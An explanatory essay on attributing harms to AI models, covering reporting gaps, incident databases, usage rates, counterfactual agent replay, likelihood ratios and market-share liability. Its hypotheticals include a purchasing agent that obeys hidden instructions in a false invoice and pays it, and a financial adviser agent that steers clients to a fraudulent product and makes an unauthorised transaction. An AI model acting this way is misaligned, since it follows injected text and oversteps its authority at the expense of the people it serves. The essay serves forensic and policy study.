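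Lee argues that this already distorts the view of Chinese models, because the companies behind them don't report criminal misuse. Others report some of it. Lee cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, which observed Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their volume of attacks after giving some of the work to DeepSeek and other open-source models. TeamT5 was still observing from outside, so its account is limited to what it could see. Lee's article is an opinion piece, but its central point is hard to dispute, since outsiders can't search a provider's logs.

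Models that people run themselves are even harder to count, because no provider has logs of their use. Alger (2026) reports that researchers at ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered", which together had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. One user or automated system can download the same model many times, so this isn't a count of users. Most of the use may also be harmless.

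Exposed servers reveal some of this hidden use, but this evidence is also biased, because careful hackers are less likely to leave files open. DeepSeek's appearance in both the Vapor Panda and Unit 42 cases may reflect its popularity among hackers in general, or only among those who got caught this way.

The distortion can be large. For example, suppose models A and B are closed, model C is open-weight, and the three were involved in 100 incidents in a year.

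| | Incidents | Chance that someone publishes the case and names the model | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 40% | 12 |
| Model B | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Model C | 50 | 4% | 2 |

A accounts for 30 per cent of the incidents but 75 per cent of the published cases, while C accounts for 50 per cent of the incidents but only 12.5 per cent of the published cases. If A's provider improved its monitoring and published 60 per cent of its incidents, A's count of published cases would rise from 12 to 18 without any increase in misuse.

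Dividing each count by its chance of publication would give the right answer, as it did for a classifier's mistakes, but nobody knows that chance for C. The two published cases would imply 100 incidents if it were 2 per cent and 25 if it were 8 per cent.

### What databases and reporting rules record

Incident databases inherit these gaps. There seems to be no published count of how often they name a specific model, and any count would depend on how "specific" is defined. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, names "DeepSeek AI" and the Hermes framework. These names help with finding similar cases, but DeepSeek has released many models, and the entry's summary doesn't give a version. The summary is labelled as AI-generated.

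The entry appears to describe the same attacker as Unit 42's report. If so, the two are not independent evidence that DeepSeek was involved, because the monitor works from published accounts. Someone counting models in a database should therefore trace each name back to whoever examined the logs or files, and count entries that rely on the same report as one identification.

Reporting rules could reveal cases that companies would rather not disclose, though what a company must record about the model varies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. Under a more specific voluntary code of practice, these providers should name the model, set out the chain of events, describe the material that shows the model's involvement, and analyse the outputs that led to the harm and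 the inputs that produced them.

California's SB 53 requires less from developers of frontier models. A report must give the incident's date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly in plain language and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It is usually due within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires much the same facts within 72 hours. A developer could meet either requirement without explaining how it knows that its model was involved.

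California's rule also covers few of the incidents in this section. Its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the theft of 2,500 personnel records would probably not qualify. All these duties fall on developers, who may never learn that a downloaded copy of their model was used in an attack.

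## From the source of an output to the cause of a harm

Suppose investigators got past the gaps in logs and reporting and established that, over one year, model A was involved in 50 per cent of AI incidents, B in 30 per cent and C in 20 per cent. They still wouldn't know which model is the most dangerous, what caused any particular harm or who should pay for it.

### Shares and rates

A model can have a large share of incidents simply because many people use it. Suppose the year had 100 incidents and 10 million conversations:

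| | Share of use | Conversations | Incidents | Incidents per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 8 million | 50 | 6.25 |
| Model B | 15% | 1.5 million | 30 | 20 |
| Model C | 5% | 0.5 million | 20 | 40 |

C's rate is 6.4 times A's, although A was involved in two and a half times as many incidents. A regulator with time for one investigation might still start with A because it has more incidents to prevent. A company choosing a model should care more about the rate. If all of A's users switched to C and C's rate stayed the same, their 8 million conversations would lead to 320 incidents instead of 50.

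But C's rate may reflect its users. If fraudsters prefer C because it is cheap, it will have a high rate even if it handles each request as safely as A does. Giving both models the same requests would help separate the two explanations.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) analyses a collection of safety tests for AI agents in which the difference between shares and rates matters. Replies from online services carried 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, but 84.6 per cent of all the tests used that route. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds of success through online services were 1.15 times those for local files, with an uncertainty range of 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either route is more dangerous.

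Rates require usage figures, which are hard to get. A provider can count the requests on its own servers but has little reason to publish the counts by model and type of task. Those counts also exclude private copies of open-weight models. The right unit of use is unclear too, since an agent can use as many tokens on one task as a chatbot uses in hundreds of conversations. Modest errors in these figures matter a lot for rarely used models. If C really had 10 per cent of use and A had 75 per cent, C's rate would be 3 times A's instead of 6.4 times.

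### One harm, many parts

The model is only one part of a deployed system. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe parts that add information, such as document search; parts that change the model's behaviour, such as fine-tuning and system prompts; and parts that block material, such as filters. Users' settings and past conversations also affect the result.

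In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a response to the supposed crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. The language model may have responded sensibly to what it received, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Each company that runs a part of the system may see only that part.

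In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which a financial adviser's AI agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, corrupted a document that the agent consults or hidden instructions in its input. A model update or weak checks on transactions could also be the cause. A fingerprint that correctly identified the base model wouldn't help investigators choose among these explanations.

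Three investigators reach different conclusions because they have different access. The provider examines the weights and training data and links the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The advisory firm, which has the logs and documents, finds that the suspicious document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured. This evidence supports a medium-confidence conclusion. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs can confirm the harmful pattern, but can't tell whether it came from the model or from what the model was given.

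Investigators also have to consider what the user asked for. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether the user directly requested them, the agent based them on its reading of an ambiguous request, or the agent started them by itself, with a fourth category for actions that investigators can't classify. A false invoice may look the same whether a criminal ordered it or a company's agent invented it, but the criminal and the company differ greatly in fault.

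### Would another model have done the same?

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if one thing had been different. For a model, the question is whether the harm would have occurred with another model in its place and everything else unchanged. Because outputs are partly random, the answer is a difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{effect of using A instead of B} = P(\text{harm} \mid A) - P(\text{harm} \mid B)$$

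Whether the choice of model mattered depends on what the criminal could have used instead. In the fraud against small firms, C wrote the email that led to the €40,000 transfer. If A or B would have written an equally convincing email around the same stolen order number, the criminal's choice of C made no difference. If both would have refused, the choice may have mattered, unless the criminal could easily have written the email without AI.

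When an agent did the harm, investigators can try to find the cause by replaying the incident with one part changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that restores an agent to a chosen step and lets it continue. An investigator can have the agent make the same decision again, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the agent sees, or swap the model from that step onward. Each version has to run many times.

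Suppose a company's purchasing agent, running on A, reads a false invoice that contains hidden instructions and pays it. Investigators rebuild the situation without real money and run each version 100 times:

| Version | Runs in which the agent pays |
|---|---|
| Original system with A | 60 |
| B instead of A | 50 |
| A, with the hidden instructions removed | 5 |
| A, with human approval required for large payments | 0 |

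The difference between A and B is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 7, so it could easily be due to chance. The hidden instructions and the missing approval rule clearly mattered.

These effects can't be treated as shares of blame, because they add up to more than 100 per cent. If a harm requires both hidden instructions and a missing rule, fixing either one prevents it, so each seems 100 per cent responsible. Shah divides the credit using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding each factor over every possible order. The first factor added has no effect and the second has the full effect, so each gets half. In an artificial failure that required two specific steps, the software assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split. However, a fraudster and a careless company aren't equally guilty just because the causal effect is split equally between them.

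The opposite problem arises when parts can replace one another. Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. If two agents would each have made the payment, removing either one would not prevent the harm, so neither counts as a cause under the test. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker could exploit this by deliberately spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents. They propose also measuring the effect of removing all the agents together. Likewise, if models A, B and C would each have written the fraudulent email, none of them counts as a cause under the test, even though a safeguard common to all three might have prevented it.

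### The limits of replay

A replay needs a control, because the harm may not recur even when nothing has changed. In the purchasing example, A declines to pay in 40 of 100 runs, so a single run in which B declines is weak evidence that B is safer.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built such a control into a test with a simulated online shop. They restored 62 failed agent runs and had other AI models choose one action to replace in each. They measured how much higher the success rate was after the replacement than after repeating the agent's original action. The best of 13 models raised success by 51.3 percentage points, but there were five failures that no model could repair. Canale and Soulis point out that replacing an action can rescue a run even if the run first went wrong elsewhere. Similarly, a human approval rule could have stopped the false invoice even though the lack of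 one was not why the agent believed it.

The replay must also match the original incident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from an agent test in which tools failed at random, then restored several copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

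That experiment shows that replays can agree with each other and still all differ from what happened. It doesn't show that replays of real incidents give wrong verdicts, because it involved no language model and the final result was the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want investigators to measure and report how well an unchanged replay matches the original. They don't accept reading the log as a substitute, because a reader can't distinguish a mistake that caused the failure from one that merely came before it.

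For models on a provider's servers, an exact match may be impossible. Shah notes that these models' answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how the servers group requests. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record of which model version, settings and retrieved documents produced an output. Investigators would then know what to replay, though someone would still have to keep the old model.

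A person's reaction is harder to reproduce than a model's output. Investigators can use B to generate the fraudulent email again, but they can't test how the accountant would have reacted to it, because she now knows about the fraud.

### How strong is the evidence?

Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, suggest asking how likely a suspected AI system is to have made the observed decisions, compared with other models. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. For evidence $E$ and models A and B, it is

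$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

A ratio of 100 means that the evidence is 100 times as probable if A was the source as it is if B was. It doesn't mean that A is 99 per cent likely to be the source. That also depends on the odds before anyone looked at the evidence:

$$\text{odds afterwards} = \text{odds beforehand} \times LR$$

Suppose there are 1,000 possible models, all equally probable beforehand, and the evidence is 100 times likelier under A than under each of the other 999. The odds for A start at 1 to 999 and rise to 100 to 999. The probability that A was the source is therefore

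$$\frac{100}{100 + 999} \approx 9\%$$

A is now by far the most probable single model, but the source is still much more likely to be one of the others. With fewer candidates, the same evidence is far more convincing:

| Equally probable candidates | Probability that A was the source |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

To reach 95 per cent with 1,000 candidates, the ratio would have to be about 19,000.

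The candidates can have different starting probabilities. If A accounted for half of all relevant use, the ratio of 100 would raise its probability from 50 to 99 per cent, however many models shared the other half. But public use may be a poor guide to what criminals use, so it is better to report the ratio itself and leave the starting odds to whoever has the rest of the evidence.

The analyst should also name the models in the comparison, because the ratio doesn't cover untested models and may be close to 1 between A and a fine-tune of A. The analyst can multiply ratios from different pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. If two classifiers favour A because of the same phrases, a ratio of 100 from each doesn't give a combined ratio of 10,000. A mistake that most models make has a ratio near 1, even if its consequences are serious.

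### What courts ask of a new method

In an ordinary civil case, a claimant usually has to show that a fact is more likely than not, so a probability of 9 per cent would fail. The court may first have to decide whether to hear the expert at all. Under the US Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, federal judges can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards for using it and how widely specialists accept it. Sardianos and colleagues stress that the error rate is only one factor and that the list isn't exhaustive. They add that national law largely governs admissibility in the EU.

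The test texts should resemble those in the case, as in the blind trials on artificial mixtures. A strong claim also requires many tests. A ratio of 100 requires a false-match rate of 1 per cent or less, even if the method never misses a text by A. An analyst would need 299 independent tests without a false match to be 95 per cent confident of that rate. The ratio of 19,000 would require about 57,000 such tests, which is one reason to narrow the candidates with other evidence first.

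Established forensic standards cover how to identify, preserve and document digital evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find that these standards don't describe model weights, prompts or retrieved documents in detail, and that AI forensics has no agreed evidentiary standards of its own. They recommend recording who handled each item, stating the confidence of each finding and saying what the investigator couldn't examine. Their workflow is a sensible starting point, but nobody has evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

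### Market-share liability

Sometimes a victim can show that a type of product caused an injury but not which company made the product. The best-known legal answer comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES using the same formula, and decades later nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken.

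An earlier case offered a partial solution. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man and one had hit him in the eye, so the court held both liable unless one could prove he hadn't fired the shot that hit. But Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, and the company responsible might not have been among them.

The court therefore created market-share liability. If a claimant sues the makers of a "substantial" share of the product, each maker pays a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the product that injured the claimant. One company had already left the case by showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born. The court accepted that market shares probably couldn't be determined exactly. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court adopted a version based on the national market.

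The majority argued that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own DES had caused. The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay a woman it had probably never harmed. Both were right, because shares that are accurate across many cases can still be wrong in a particular case.

Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that the doctrine suits AI because a few very large companies dominate the industry, their models are similar, and some harms may appear only years later. Victims who can't identify the model would have someone to sue, and companies would have a reason to keep track of their products. A provider with good logs or a reliable watermark could clear itself much as the late entrant to the DES market did.

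The main objection is that AI models aren't identical, and market share is a fair measure only when every product is equally risky. If A, B and C had the usage and incident figures above, dividing €100,000 by market share would charge A's provider €80,000 and C's €5,000. Dividing it by share of incidents would charge them €50,000 and €20,000. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, criticises courts for limiting the doctrine to interchangeable products and proposes proportional liability for products that differ. For AI, that would require reliable incident rates as well as usage figures.

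Copies of one open-weight model are interchangeable, but their original maker is known. The victim doesn't know who ran the copy, so the market to divide would be the market for hosting the model, which wouldn't include a criminal's private copy.

Courts would probably be reluctant to apply market-share liability to AI models. Reed Smith's *The Continuing Demise of Market Share Liability* surveys the US states and finds widespread rejection of the doctrine. Reed Smith defends companies and openly dislikes the doctrine, but its list of rulings and statutes is long. Georgia bans market-share claims against manufacturers by statute, and New York limits them to the drug DES. New Hampshire is an exception because it allowed a version for petrol from different suppliers that had mixed together. In June 2026, a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to apply the doctrine to ultra-processed food because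 the products weren't interchangeable and the claimant couldn't realistically sue most of the market. A provider could make both arguments about AI models and their thousands of fine-tunes.

Market-share liability also spares the claimant only from proving which company made the product. The claimant must still show that the companies did something that makes them legally liable, and a provider with reasonable safeguards might not be liable when a criminal misuses its model.

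Other proposals address different gaps. Gordon-Tapier and Parchomovsky (2026) would hold the developers of generative AI tools liable as manufacturers for deepfakes, because the users who make them are hard to identify and usually can't pay. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence as the main basis for liability but add a malfunction doctrine. In product cases, such a doctrine lets a court infer a defect from how a product failed, without proof of exactly what was wrong.

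*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) considers a supply chain in which one company provides the data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. It draws on US rules for cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor owes a share and has to prove that it should pay less. It also proposes moving liability towards whoever removed a model's safeguards.

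Estimated shares may be most useful in claims by groups. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) observes that some AI injuries can be shown statistically only for a group. If 1,000 firms lost similar sums to a campaign of fraudulent emails and A wrote half of those that led to payments, a court could hold A's provider liable for half the losses without deciding which firms A's emails had deceived. The court would first have to find the provider at fault.
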